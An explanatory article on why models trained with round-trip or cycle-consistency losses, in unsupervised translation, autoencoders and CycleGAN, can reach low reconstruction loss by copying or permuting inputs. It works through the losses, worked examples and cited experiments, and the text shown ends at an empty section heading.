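# Copying as a shortcut in round-trip training: how a model can satisfy a reconstruction loss without doing the task

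## What is a round-trip training objective?

A round-trip training objective has a machine-learning model convert an input into another form and back, and scores it on how close the result is to the original. For example, if the input is the English sentence "A man in an orange hat is staring at something" and the other form is German, the model can copy the English sentence in both directions and get a perfect score without translating anything. *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT* (Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues, 2023) gives a very similar real example, in which a model that was supposed to translate an English caption about a man in an orange hat into German returned the English caption with one misspelled word corrected.

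In round-trip training, a forward model maps the input to a sentence called the intermediate, and a backward model maps the intermediate back to the input. The two models are often one network given different instructions. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the recovered input is from the original. Many papers call this a cyclic or cycle-consistency objective. Copying means producing an intermediate that repeats all or most of the input instead of converting it.

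In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on language models for chemistry, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) write x for the input, y = f(x) for the intermediate that the forward model f produces, and x′ = g(y) = g(f(x)) for what the backward model g recovers. Training aims to bring x′ as close to x as possible. The method is attractive because it needs only a supply of inputs, without a correct y for each one. This also means that no term in the objective depends on whether y is correct.

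### Autoencoders and the identity function

The simplest round trip is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a code, which is a list of numbers in a hidden layer, and a decoder turns the code back into the input. People train autoencoders to get the code, since the output only duplicates the input. If a network can compress images of several hundred pixels into thirty numbers each and still restore them, it must be using some regularity in how such images look.

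A code as large as the input removes this pressure. *Generative Class-conditional Autoencoders* (2014) states that a network whose hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the data can reconstruct perfectly by learning the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The tutorial *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes weights that do this. Each input feature connects to its own hidden unit with weight one, all other connections have weight zero, and the connections from the hidden layer to the output mirror those from the input. In a simple linear network with three inputs and four hidden units, the input (5, 2, 7) becomes the code (5, 2, 7, 0) and comes out as (5, 2, 7). The same weights reconstruct pure noise just as well, so they contain no knowledge of the data.

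*Autoencoders*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that a network that learns g(f(x)) = x everywhere is not especially useful. Designers therefore restrict autoencoders so that they cannot copy perfectly. A restriction on what the intermediate may contain or pass on is called a bottleneck, and the most obvious example is a small code.

Another remedy is to keep the code large but corrupt the input. Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced this method, denoising autoencoding, in the 2008 paper *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, which proposed that a good code should be robust to partial destruction of the input. A random procedure C corrupts x, the network receives only C(x), and the loss compares the network's output with the clean x. The identity function now fails because it reproduces the corruption.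 To fill in missing values, the network has to learn which values usually occur together.

This remedy is very important for text. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* that a sentence autoencoder with attention (a mechanism that gives the decoder access to every input word as it generates the output) very quickly learns to copy the input word by word. It would copy a string of random words equally well. But if the input is shuffled to "a man an in orange hat", the network can restore the sentence only if it has learned something about English word order.

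### Why translation without sentence pairs needs a round trip

A translation model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step of writing, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, added up over the sentence. A probability of 1 for the right token adds 0 to the loss, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

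In ordinary training, a human translation determines which token is right. Unsupervised translation models learn from separate texts in each language, with no translated sentence pairs, so there is no German answer to check against for a given English sentence. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) calls the task ill-posed because there are many possible ways to match the sentences of one language with those of another. A model that answered every English sentence with fluent, unrelated German would pass any test of the German alone.

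Round-trip training needs no reference translation because the original sentence serves as the correct answer. The model translates the sentence into German and back, and cross-entropy compares the result with the original token by token. If the German is unrelated to the original, the backward model cannot reliably recover the sentence, and the loss stays high. The loss therefore tests the German only indirectly, by checking whether the backward model can recover the original from it. A good translation passes this test, but so does any other intermediate output from which the original is easy to recover.

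### The training loop of 2018

Two groups presented working systems of this kind at the same conference in 2018. Lample and colleagues described theirs in the paper just mentioned on monolingual corpora, and Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018) described theirs in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. The systems differ in detail but share the same basic loop, and the work on copying developed from it.

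Both groups began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They aligned the embeddings of the two languages without using any translated text, so that a French word lies near its English counterpart. Lample and colleagues derived a rough dictionary from the aligned embeddings and used it for their first translator, which replaced words one at a time. Artetxe and colleagues built the aligned embeddings into the encoder and kept them fixed. Each system used a single encoder for both languages, intended to give similar codes to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language.

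Training then begins by teaching the network to repair damaged sentences in each language separately. It receives a damaged French sentence and learns to write the clean French one, and does the same for English. To damage the sentences, Lample and colleagues dropped each word with a probability of one in ten and shuffled the rest so that no word moved more than about three places. Artetxe and colleagues swapped neighbouring words at random, making half as many swaps as the sentence had words.

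Next, the current model translates a clean English sentence into French. It does not learn from this step. Early in training, the French is poor.

On the way back, the network receives its own French sentence as input and learns to write the original English. The input may be clumsy, but the target is a sentence that a person wrote, so the procedure can improve on its own output. Using a model's translations as the input side of new training pairs is called back-translation. It is called online back-translation when the current model makes new pairs at every step.

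Finally, the same process runs from French to English and back to French. In Artetxe and colleagues' system, each cycle has four batches: repair in one language, repair in the other, and a round trip starting from each. They ran 300,000 iterations, which took four to five days on one graphics processor. In their first paper, Lample and colleagues instead translated the whole text collection with a frozen model before each new round of training.

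The trip from English to French and back trains only the step from French to English. Lample and colleagues state in the follow-up that they send no error signal back through the model that produced the translation; they tried it and saw no improvement. The opposite trip, from French to English and back, trains the English-to-French step, which has to recover the original French. Each direction therefore produces the other's training inputs, and better translations in one direction make better inputs for the other.

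The gains are visible in single sentences. The word-by-word dictionary of Lample and colleagues translated the French "une photo d'une rue bondée en ville" as "a photo a street crowded in city". After three rounds of training, their model translated it as "a picture of a crowded street in a city". They argue that the model improves because a bad translation resembles a noisy sentence, which the other half of the training teaches it to repair.

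Researchers compare whole systems using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. On English-to-French news text, Artetxe and colleagues measured 6.25 for plain word substitution, 5.33 for a model trained on repair alone, and 15.13 for a model trained on both repair and the round trip. In the follow-up system of Lample and colleagues, removing either the repair or the round trip lowered the score from 25.1 to 0.0.

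Their first system depended much less on the round trip. On short image captions, it scored 27.48 from English to French after one round, and removing the round trip lowered the score by only two points. Removing the pretrained embeddings as well lowered it to 8.78, so aligned embeddings can account for a good part of the performance on simple sentences. Removing the noise did more harm than removing the round trip alone. The score fell to 16.76, which the paper attributes to the model merely learning to copy its input.

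### The two losses, and what the vocabulary permits

Write P(a | b) for the probability that the network, under instruction to write in the language of a, gives to the sentence a after reading b. Minus the logarithm of this is the cross-entropy loss for the whole sentence. For an English sentence x, with C as the noise procedure and f as the forward model into French, the two losses are:

Denoising loss: D(x) = −log P(x | C(x))

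Round-trip loss: R(x) = −log P(x | f(x))

The loss for a French sentence z has the same two terms with the roles swapped, −log P(z | C(z)) and −log P(z | g(z)). Lample and colleagues average each of the four terms over the available sentences and minimise their unweighted sum.

The formulas for D and R differ only in the term after the conditioning bar. In D that term is C(x), a version of x damaged by a fixed random procedure and outside the network's influence, while in R it is f(x), which the network writes itself. French does not appear in the formula and enters only through the instruction given to f. If f returns x unchanged, the round-trip loss becomes −log P(x | x), which a network can reduce to zero by repeating its input.

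Whether f can return x depends on the vocabulary. The two systems at the 2018 conference kept a separate word list for each language, so a decoder told to write French could pick only from the French list. Some spellings appear on both lists ("chair" is also the French for flesh), but the decoder could not copy a whole English sentence. The separate lists could also block words that should be copied. Artetxe and colleagues report that their system turned the name Tymoshenko into "Ebferchenko".

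In the follow-up, Lample and colleagues replaced the separate lists with one shared vocabulary of word pieces, learned on the joined texts of both languages. A marker at the start of the output sets the language the model should write. Related languages have many pieces in common, and these link the two languages without a dictionary. On English to French, separate word embeddings aligned afterwards gave 18.5 BLEU, word pieces treated the same way gave 22.0, and word pieces learned on the joined texts gave 25.1. This large gain explains why later systems kept the design. But Liu and colleagues observe that such a model can write a token in the wrong language at any step, and that each token influences those after it.

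These systems also used the round trip to choose among trained models. Ordinary BLEU requires reference translations, so Lample and colleagues instead translated sentences into the other language and back and computed BLEU between the originals and the reconstructions. The rank correlation between this score and true translation quality averaged 0.95 for deciding when to stop training and was 0.75 for choosing between settings (1 would be perfect agreement). Those correlations come from a system with separate word lists. A model with a shared vocabulary could score 100 on the same test by copying in both directions.

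### Where round trips are in use today

Round-trip training still suits translation for languages with little text. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, translate English sentences into Wolof, Central Aymara and four other languages and back, and use the match as a reward. The standard reference for images is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* to turn horses into zebras or photographs into Monets without matched pictures. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) apply a variant to brain scans in *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis*. In chemistry, Kong and colleagues go from a molecule to a description and back, while *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*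 (2026) describes a model that proposes ingredients for a target molecule and earns part of its reward when a separate, frozen predictor gets from those ingredients back to the target. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, train search agents by trying to reconstruct the user's question from the record of the search, and they trace the idea to unsupervised translation and image translation. The newest field is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have one language model describe another's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading) in plain English, and a further model rebuild the activations from that description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends this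 by giving the describing model activations from 28 layers at once, while still reconstructing those of a single layer.

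## Why does copying the input satisfy the reconstruction loss?

Copying satisfies the round-trip loss, R(x) = −log P(x | f(x)), because the loss measures only how well the backward model can recover the input. The loss is therefore also zero for any other invertible f, one that never maps two inputs to the same output, as long as the backward model reverses it. For example, a cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet turns "dog" into "eph". A backward model that moves each letter back has a loss of zero, even though neither model can translate between English and German.

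*The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* (Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla, 2024) describes two ways in which a translation model can meet the objective and still be completely wrong. The first is to produce outputs outside the target language, as happens with copying or the cipher. The second is to produce good sentences of the target language but pair them with the wrong inputs, while the backward model reverses the pairing and recovers the original inputs. All of these solutions have the same loss, and which one a network reaches depends on training, including the parameters that the two directions share.

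### Three perfect scores with two words

Suppose that English has only the words "dog" and "cat", and German only "Hund" and "Katze". In English text 70% of the words are "dog" and 30% are "cat", and in German text 70% are "Hund" and 30% are "Katze". Here are four possible forward models, each with the best backward model for it:

| Forward model | "dog" becomes | "cat" becomes | Round-trip loss | Only German words? | Same word frequencies as German text? |
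|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dictionary | Hund | Katze | 0 | yes | yes |
| Swapped dictionary | Katze | Hund | 0 | yes | no |
| Copying | dog | cat | 0 | no | no |
| One word for everything | Hund | Hund | 0.61 | yes | no |

The correct dictionary, the swapped dictionary and copying all let the backward model recover every word with probability 1. A round trip that starts from German gives the same result, since the swapped dictionary turns "Hund" into "cat" and "cat" back into "Hund".

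The round-trip loss penalises only the forward model that writes "Hund" for everything. A backward model that reads "Hund" can do no better than give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. The loss therefore penalises a forward model only for throwing information away.

Adding the denoising loss does not change this, because under that loss the instruction to write German appears only with damaged German sentences. A network could repair those perfectly and still output English for every English sentence.

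The round trip does narrow the set of possible mappings, though. *ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example of the same size, which has two items on each side, all with probability 0.5. Let δ be the probability that an item goes to its correct partner. Every value of δ from 0 to 1 produces the right output frequencies. At δ = 0.5, each output is equally likely to come from either input, so reconstruction is no better than chance. Reconstruction is perfect only at δ = 1, where every item goes to its correct partner, and at δ = 0, where the partners are swapped. The round trip rules out the mappings in between, but Li and colleagues conclude that choosing between the remaining two takes some paired examples.

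### Which constraint removes which wrong solution

Requiring the output to consist of German words prevents copying. The two systems from 2018 enforced this requirement by using a separate word list for each language, but a model with a shared vocabulary can output words from either language. The requirement doesn't rule out the swapped dictionary, which outputs only German words.

Comparing word frequencies with real German text can rule out the swapped dictionary, which writes "Katze" 70% of the time when the real frequency is 30%. But the round-trip loss doesn't include this comparison, so the swap still has zero loss however unequal the frequencies are. CycleGAN adds a comparison with the target domain by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the model's outputs from real examples. Such a check would also detect copying here, because "dog" never occurs in German text.

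Matching frequencies without the round trip is not enough either. Zhu and colleagues introduced the cycle loss because a network with enough capacity could map its inputs to any random permutation of the target images and still match their distribution. In the two-word example, only the correct dictionary satisfies both constraints, but if both words had a frequency of 0.5, the swapped dictionary would too.

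Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, work out the full set of solutions that satisfy both constraints exactly. Take one perfect pair, f and g, and any reshuffling φ of the inputs that preserves their probabilities. Now reshuffle before translating, and undo the reshuffling after translating back. The new forward model is f(φ(x)) and the new backward model is φ⁻¹(g(y)). The round trip still returns x:

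φ⁻¹(g(f(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

The output frequencies stay the same too, because φ preserves the input frequencies. Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such reshuffling. So there are as many perfect solutions as reshufflings that preserve the probabilities. For ten words, there are 3,628,800 possible dictionaries if the words are all equally frequent, but only one if their frequencies all differ.

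Continuous data always allow more than one solution. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bell curve, which looks the same after every value is reflected across the mean. They also show existing methods turning a handwritten 7 into a different digit when the task was only to rotate it.

Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, so copying the input would have been the natural solution. The network instead learned to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. It had no connections that carried the image around its narrow middle layer, and the researchers suspect that a network's architecture strongly influences which solution it finds.

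CycleGAN has an optional identity term, which penalises a model for altering images that already belong to the target domain. The term discourages permutations of this kind, but a model that copies every input incurs no penalty from it. Moriakov and colleagues add that designers have to keep the term weak when the two domains look very different, and advise against using CycleGAN for such pairs in critical applications like medical imaging.

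Text offers more clues to the correct translation than images do, because words differ greatly in frequency. Most whole sentences occur only once even in a large collection, but the frequencies of word combinations can also help. If "dog" often occurs with "barks", a model that swaps the German words for "dog" and "cat" will write about barking cats far more often than German writers do.

Another solution is to supply some pairing information. Shrestha and colleagues describe an earlier method that sorts both collections by label and matches the distributions group by group, which requires a label on every item. They prove that one correctly aligned pair can be enough. Their proof assumes that the true mapping is smooth and invertible, and that each input feature affects only some output features, in a pattern that distinguishes the input features. The learner must also choose the mapping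 with the fewest such dependencies. These conditions leave few wrong mappings, and a randomly drawn pair rules out all of them with probability one. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, they recommend up to ten pairs. With only two words to translate, one pair is enough because matching "dog" with "Hund" leaves only "Katze" for "cat".

### When a correct translation scores worse than a copy

In the two-word example, copying and translation give the same reconstruction loss. With real languages, copying can give a lower loss, because a correct translation often drops information that the backward model needs to recover the input.

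The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the input X that remains once the intermediate Y is known. Li and colleagues prove that the average reconstruction loss equals H(X|Y) plus a nonnegative term for the backward model's errors. Even an ideal backward model therefore cannot reduce the average reconstruction loss below H(X|Y).

German has an informal "du" and a formal "Sie", and English translates both as "you". In a German-English-German round trip, the backward model reads "you" and has to restore the right German word. If both are equally likely, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If "du" accounts for 80% of cases, the lowest average loss is 0.50 nats. Context lowers it further, since a sentence that addresses a professor by title was probably formal. If the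 forward model copies the German sentence instead of translating it, the backward model can read "du" or "Sie" directly and reproduce it with no loss.

These losses add up over a sentence. With two independent fifty-fifty choices of this kind, an ideal backward model restores the exact original only one time in four, and the loss is at least 1.39. Translating from English also loses information, for instance when a translator renders both "begin" and "start" as "beginnen". Copying can therefore never score worse than a correct translation, and it scores better wherever the translation loses a distinction that the source language makes.

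A forward model can also lower the loss without copying everything. It might write "you" for "du" and "You" for "Sie", marking the formal pronoun with a capital letter that a reader would take for a typing habit. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020) describes a similar problem in a study of thigh scans. When many inputs should have the same output, the cycle loss forces the forward model to leave unwanted remnants of the input in the translated image so that the backward model can restore it. To prevent this, the paper drops that round trip from the loss and doubles the weight of the opposite one.

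Other image researchers kept both round trips but passed the missing detail separately. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) notes that CycleGAN assumes a nearly one-to-one mapping and does badly where one input has many valid outputs. It adds extra variables to both domains and runs the cycle over the enlarged domains. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) proves that strict cycle consistency makes the translation model deterministic, with one fixed output per input. It uses a weaker constraint, in which the model translates back using the style of the original image. For the German example, this would mean giving the backward model a separate tag, "informal" or "formal". The minimum loss for that word would then fall to zero, even if the English sentence contained no trace of the difference.

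Round-trip scores can still track translation quality very well when models have not trained on the score and already write in the language the instruction names. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested six variants of large language models that met both conditions, having them translate English passages into seven languages and back. The share of passages that came back in good condition had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings of the same models on the website LMArena.

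Statistical translation systems, which came before neural ones, copied words, and this made their round-trip scores misleading. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, 2023) attributes the contradictory findings about round-trip evaluation to this copying, which neural systems don't do.

### The case for the objective

*Dual Reconstruction* (Xu, Niu and Carpuat, 2020) gives the most developed theoretical defence of round-trip training. It compares round-trip training with an ideal objective, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model produces a given real German sentence when it translates a randomly drawn English one. The marginal likelihood is highest when the model's German has exactly the distribution of real German, but it can't be computed in practice because that would mean summing over every possible English sentence.

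Their dual reconstruction objective is the sum of the two round trips, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. For the trip from German to English and back they show that

J = I − H − KL

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the English intermediate contains about the German input. H is the entropy of the German sentences, which depends only on the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the backward model is from the ideal one for this forward model and is zero when the two match. The objective is therefore highest when the intermediate contains as much information about the input as possible and the backward model matches the ideal one.

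Xu and colleagues then prove that, under their assumptions, the model's outputs at this optimum have the same distributions as the real languages, as they do at the optimum of the marginal likelihood. If this result applied to copying models, a copier could not be optimal, because its "German" would have the distribution of English.

The theorem does not apply to a model with a shared vocabulary that copies its English input, because the definition of the objective restricts each model's output to sentences of its target language.

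The theorem also assumes that the models have enough capacity and that their mutual information stays between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit excludes models that ignore their input, and the upper limit is meant to keep models robust to noise in the input. Copying preserves all the information in the source text, so its mutual information equals the text's entropy and exceeds any upper limit set below that.

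The proof also requires every translation probability to be nonzero, because one step multiplies two equations and cancels those probabilities. The swapped dictionary doesn't meet this condition. With frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, it writes only German words and reaches the maximum of the objective, even though its output frequencies are wrong. Real networks meet the condition because they give every token at least a tiny probability. But the more certain a network becomes of its swapped dictionary, the closer it gets to the maximum, and in practice the difference can be too small to matter.

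Even where the theorem applies, it fixes only the output distributions and the amount of information that gets through, not which sentence goes with which. If "Hund" and "Katze" were equally frequent, the swapped dictionary would still satisfy the theorem. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) argues that, for images too, neither invertibility nor a match with the target domain guarantees that an item keeps its meaning.

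Xu and colleagues infer from the theorem that an extra language-model term, which rewards outputs that resemble the target language, is redundant. Their experiments support this in the setting they tested, where the term added only 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU. But all of their models had first trained on human translations (4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 200,000 for Turkish), so they had already learned which language to write. For a model with a shared vocabulary and no sentence pairs, a term that penalises English outputs would be useful because it would enforce the restriction that the theorem assumes.

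### Why back-translation works at all

If so many wrong solutions have a perfect score, the success of unsupervised translation needs an explanation. The usual explanations are that languages share some words, that their common words occur equally often, and that their grammars are alike. Guerin and colleagues tested these one at a time on artificial languages, where they could control every property.

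Each language had a grammar with six switches for word order, such as whether the subject comes before or after the verb phrase, and 1,374 invented words. For each language they generated 100,000 training sentences, independently of the other language, so neither collection was a translation of the other. They trained the shared-vocabulary system that Lample and colleagues had published in 2018, with denoising and online back-translation, and tested it on 10,000 sentence pairs with known translations. The results below are for languages with the same grammar:

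| Relation between the two languages | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Identical | 98.8 |
| Entirely different words | 2.5 |
| Different words, except for 30% that both share | 23.0 |
| Different words with matching frequencies | 10.1 |
| Different words, with ten topics of matching frequency | 11.9 |
| Different words, plus a complete dictionary for training | 72.1 |
| Different words, plus 1,000 translated sentences for training | 96.0 |

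The row for entirely different words shows the two-word example on a larger scale. Across the five grammars that Guerin and colleagues tried in this condition, the translation score never reached 7, although the round trip's BLEU score was above 70 every time. Training had lowered the loss as intended, and the models produced sentences with largely the right sequence of nouns, verbs and adjectives. But the model had learned a consistent, shuffled dictionary, in which it nearly always gave a noun the same wrong translation. The entropy of its choices was 0.05 bits, against 7.3 for random picks among the nouns.

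Shared words helped the model less than their score suggests. They made up 92% of the words it translated with any success, so knowing them did little to help it find the others. Matching word frequencies helped even less. Pairing words by frequency rank alone would have given a very good translation, but the trained model made almost no use of this and translated common words no better than rare ones. This is less surprising given that no term in the loss compares the frequencies of the model's outputs with those of real text.

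When the vocabulary was the same, each additional grammatical switch that differed lowered the score by about 8 BLEU on average, but the effect varied widely between switches. Moving the subject behind the verb phrase lowered the score to 45.4, below the 51.0 that copying the input would have scored. Changing the position of relative clauses gave 73.17, exactly the score for copying. Guerin and colleagues conclude that copying does not explain the differences between switches in general, and most of the scores support this. For example, one model reached 94.8 where copying would have scored 42.4. The result for relative clauses, though, is consistent with the model having simply copied its input.

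They then added a little meaning by sorting the words into topics and drawing each sentence's words from a single topic. When the two topics were equally common, two of the four training runs put about 65% of the words in the right topic and the other two only about 35%, as if each run had matched the topics at random. When the topics made up 30% and 70% of the text, the runs mostly found the right match and put between 55% and 76% of the words in the correct topic. Unequal frequencies therefore helped prevent the model from swapping the topics in this experiment.

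Direct supervision made by far the largest difference. Training on the 1,000 translated sentences alone gave only 31.5 BLEU, but combining them with back-translation gave 96.0. When the languages differed in grammar as well as vocabulary, the same combination gave between 67 and 85. This agrees with the theory, in which a few known pairs can determine which of several solutions with equal loss the model learns.

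The same system learns to translate between English and French without any sentence pairs, so real languages must offer something that these artificial ones lack. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that it is the rich dependencies of meaning between words, which are parallel across languages. They support this mostly by elimination. Ten topics raised the score only from 10.1, with matching frequencies alone, to 11.9, and they did not test whether a language with more realistic meanings would score higher.

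## Why does training arrive at copying instead of translation?

Translation, copying and a shuffled dictionary can all bring the round-trip loss close to zero, so the loss alone cannot explain why a model ends up copying, and the explanation has to come from the course of training. If the model copies its input early on, training can reinforce the copying, because the model generates its own training inputs and uses one network for both directions.

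### Which step learns from the loss

In online back-translation, the reconstruction loss trains only the step that recovers the input x from the intermediate output y, because the gradient stops at y. If y is a copy of x, the update does not compare it with the translation the model could have written instead.

Lample and colleagues contrast this with dual learning, an earlier method that does send the gradient back through the model that wrote the intermediate, so the loss would directly favour intermediates from which x is easy to recover. In online back-translation, copying has to spread through the weights that both directions share instead. An update that makes the network better at repeating its input when writing English can also make it more likely to repeat its input when writing French.

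The training examples show why the instruction may fail to prevent this:

| Training example | Language of input | Instruction | Language of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, English | English | write English | English |
| Denoising, French | French | write French | French |
| Round trip from English, translated intermediate | French | write English | English |
| Round trip from French, translated intermediate | English | write French | French |
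| Round trip from English, copied intermediate | English | write English | English |
| Round trip from French, copied intermediate | French | write French | French |

When the intermediates are translations, the network has to follow the instruction and change the language. Once every intermediate is a copy, the instruction always names the language the input is already in, so a network that ignores the instruction and keeps the input's language makes no mistakes in training. That network returns English when a user asks it to translate English into French.

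### One sentence through two updates

Suppose the English sentence is "a man in a hat" and the model, told to write French, produces "un homme in a hat". In the first update, the model reads this mixture and learns to write "a man in a hat". It has to translate "un" and "homme", but it can copy "in", "a" and "hat" from its input, so three of the five words train it to copy.

Suppose this makes copying slightly more likely, and the next intermediate is "un man in a hat". In the second update, only "un" requires translation, and the other four words train copying. If the next intermediate is "a man in a hat", all five words train copying. Real training takes much smaller steps over many sentences, but the same kind of feedback applies. This feedback can also favour translation. If the first intermediate had been "un homme dans un hat", four of the five words would have trained the network to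 translate.

The pressure toward copying is probably strongest early in training. With cross-entropy, the correction to the right token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. A word the network copies with probability 0.95 produces a correction of 0.05, while a word it translates with probability 0.5 produces a correction of 0.5. Words the network already copies well therefore change it little, and the remaining translated words have a larger effect than their number suggests.

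Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, describe copying as a trivial action for such a network, "reinforced by training on copied back-translations". Liu and colleagues saw the back-translation loss fall while copying increased, as expected under this account, but their observation does not separate the effect of this feedback from other causes. A direct test would give the two translation directions separate weights, keep everything else the same and count the copied words. Lample and colleagues trained a version with separate decoders, which scored 24.6 BLEU from English to French, against 25.1 with a shared decoder. Since both versions translated, the comparison cannot show whether sharing spreads copying.

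### How readily translation models learn to copy

Experiments with ordinary translation data show that a small number of copied sentences can be enough to teach a network to copy. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on a clean collection of about 83 million words per language. They then added faulty sentence pairs, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data, and measured BLEU:

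| Faulty pairs added | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German on both sides, neural system | 27.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| German on both sides, statistical system | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| English on both sides, neural system | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Mismatched sentences, neural system | 27.2 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 |

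Untranslated German did far more damage than sentences paired with the wrong translation. At 20% untranslated German, the neural system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. Its scores rose early in training and then fell, which Khayrallah and Koehn attribute to overfitting on the copied pairs. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that such pairs, including those whose targets only partly copied the source, made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of two widely used training collections.

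Training pairs with English on both sides did almost no harm. A likely reason is that the test inputs were all German, so the network could learn to copy English and still translate German. Pairs with German on both sides trained it to copy German, which conflicted with learning to translate it.

If the intermediate is copied English, the resulting training pair has English on both sides and an instruction to write English. This is harmless for a system that only translates into English. But a network that works in both directions also has to turn English into French, and the pair becomes harmful if it teaches the network to copy English regardless of the instruction.

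A network can learn both to copy and to translate when the input makes clear which is wanted. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, gave an English-to-French system extra training pairs with the same French sentence on both sides. They labeled every French word on the input side so that it couldn't be mistaken for an English word. The system's average cross-entropy was 0.33 on unseen copied sentences and 58.52 on real translation. It had learned to copy almost perfectly and could still translate. Its BLEU score rose from 31.25 to 32.01 on one test of parliamentary text and fell from 33.06 to 32.33 on news.

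### Where copying stops being easy

Long repetitive text is much harder to copy than ordinary sentences. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce such text exactly, even when it fitted easily into the models' input. The tests used lists of 200 to 500 measurements and strings of about 130 to 4,000 characters made from only two symbols. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, often to well below 50%.

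To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the strings correctly less often when more of the repetition remained.

A network can copy in two ways. It can keep track of its position, so that the fortieth output token comes from the fortieth input token. It can also look at the last few tokens it wrote, find the same tokens in the input and write whatever follows them there. This matching fails when the same few tokens occur in several places. Wen and colleagues prove that two network layers are enough to copy by position over a wide range of lengths, so the architecture permits an exact solution. But the attention patterns of a small network they trained showed a mixture of both methods. Training a larger model, Qwen3-8B, specifically on copying did not remove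 the failures.

An image caption of a dozen words rarely causes this problem. In "a man in an orange hat", the words "an orange" occur only once, so matching them is enough to find the next word, "hat". Copying is therefore easy for most sentences in translation training, though not for text in general.

### Tied embeddings and a shared vocabulary

A decoder scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the decoder's output vector and that token's vector, and a higher score makes the token more likely. With tied embeddings, these token vectors are the same ones the network uses to read its input. When two languages also share one vocabulary, the decoder can choose a token from either language at every step.

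If the embedding of "hat" is (1, 0) and that of the French "chapeau" is (0.8, 0.6), both have length one and point in similar directions, as good alignment requires. If the decoder passes on the embedding of "hat" unchanged, "hat" scores 1 and "chapeau" scores 0.8. Among vectors of equal length, a vector always scores highest against itself, so the translation scores lower however good the alignment is. To write "chapeau", the network has to learn to change the vector. Real embeddings vary in length and pass through several layers, so this example shows only why repeating a token can take less learning than translating it.

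*MASS* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way that copying can arise in common translation networks. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Together with attention, they let the decoder's last layer depend directly on the embedding of an input token.

Liu and colleagues list tied embeddings among the causes of copying, but they infer this from the architecture, not from a test with untied embeddings. The closest test comes from zero-shot translation, in which a model translates between two languages that it has seen paired only with other languages. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that such models often write in the wrong language and that separating the decoder's vocabulary by language improves their translations.

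In that setting, wrong-language output is more common when the two vocabularies overlap. Unsupervised systems instead copy more between distant languages such as English and Gujarati, which share few words and use different scripts. A shared vocabulary makes copying possible in both settings, but it cannot explain why copying is more common between distant languages. The French system of Lample and colleagues also shared its embeddings between languages and between encoder and decoder, and it still learned to translate.

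### Denoising as practice in copying

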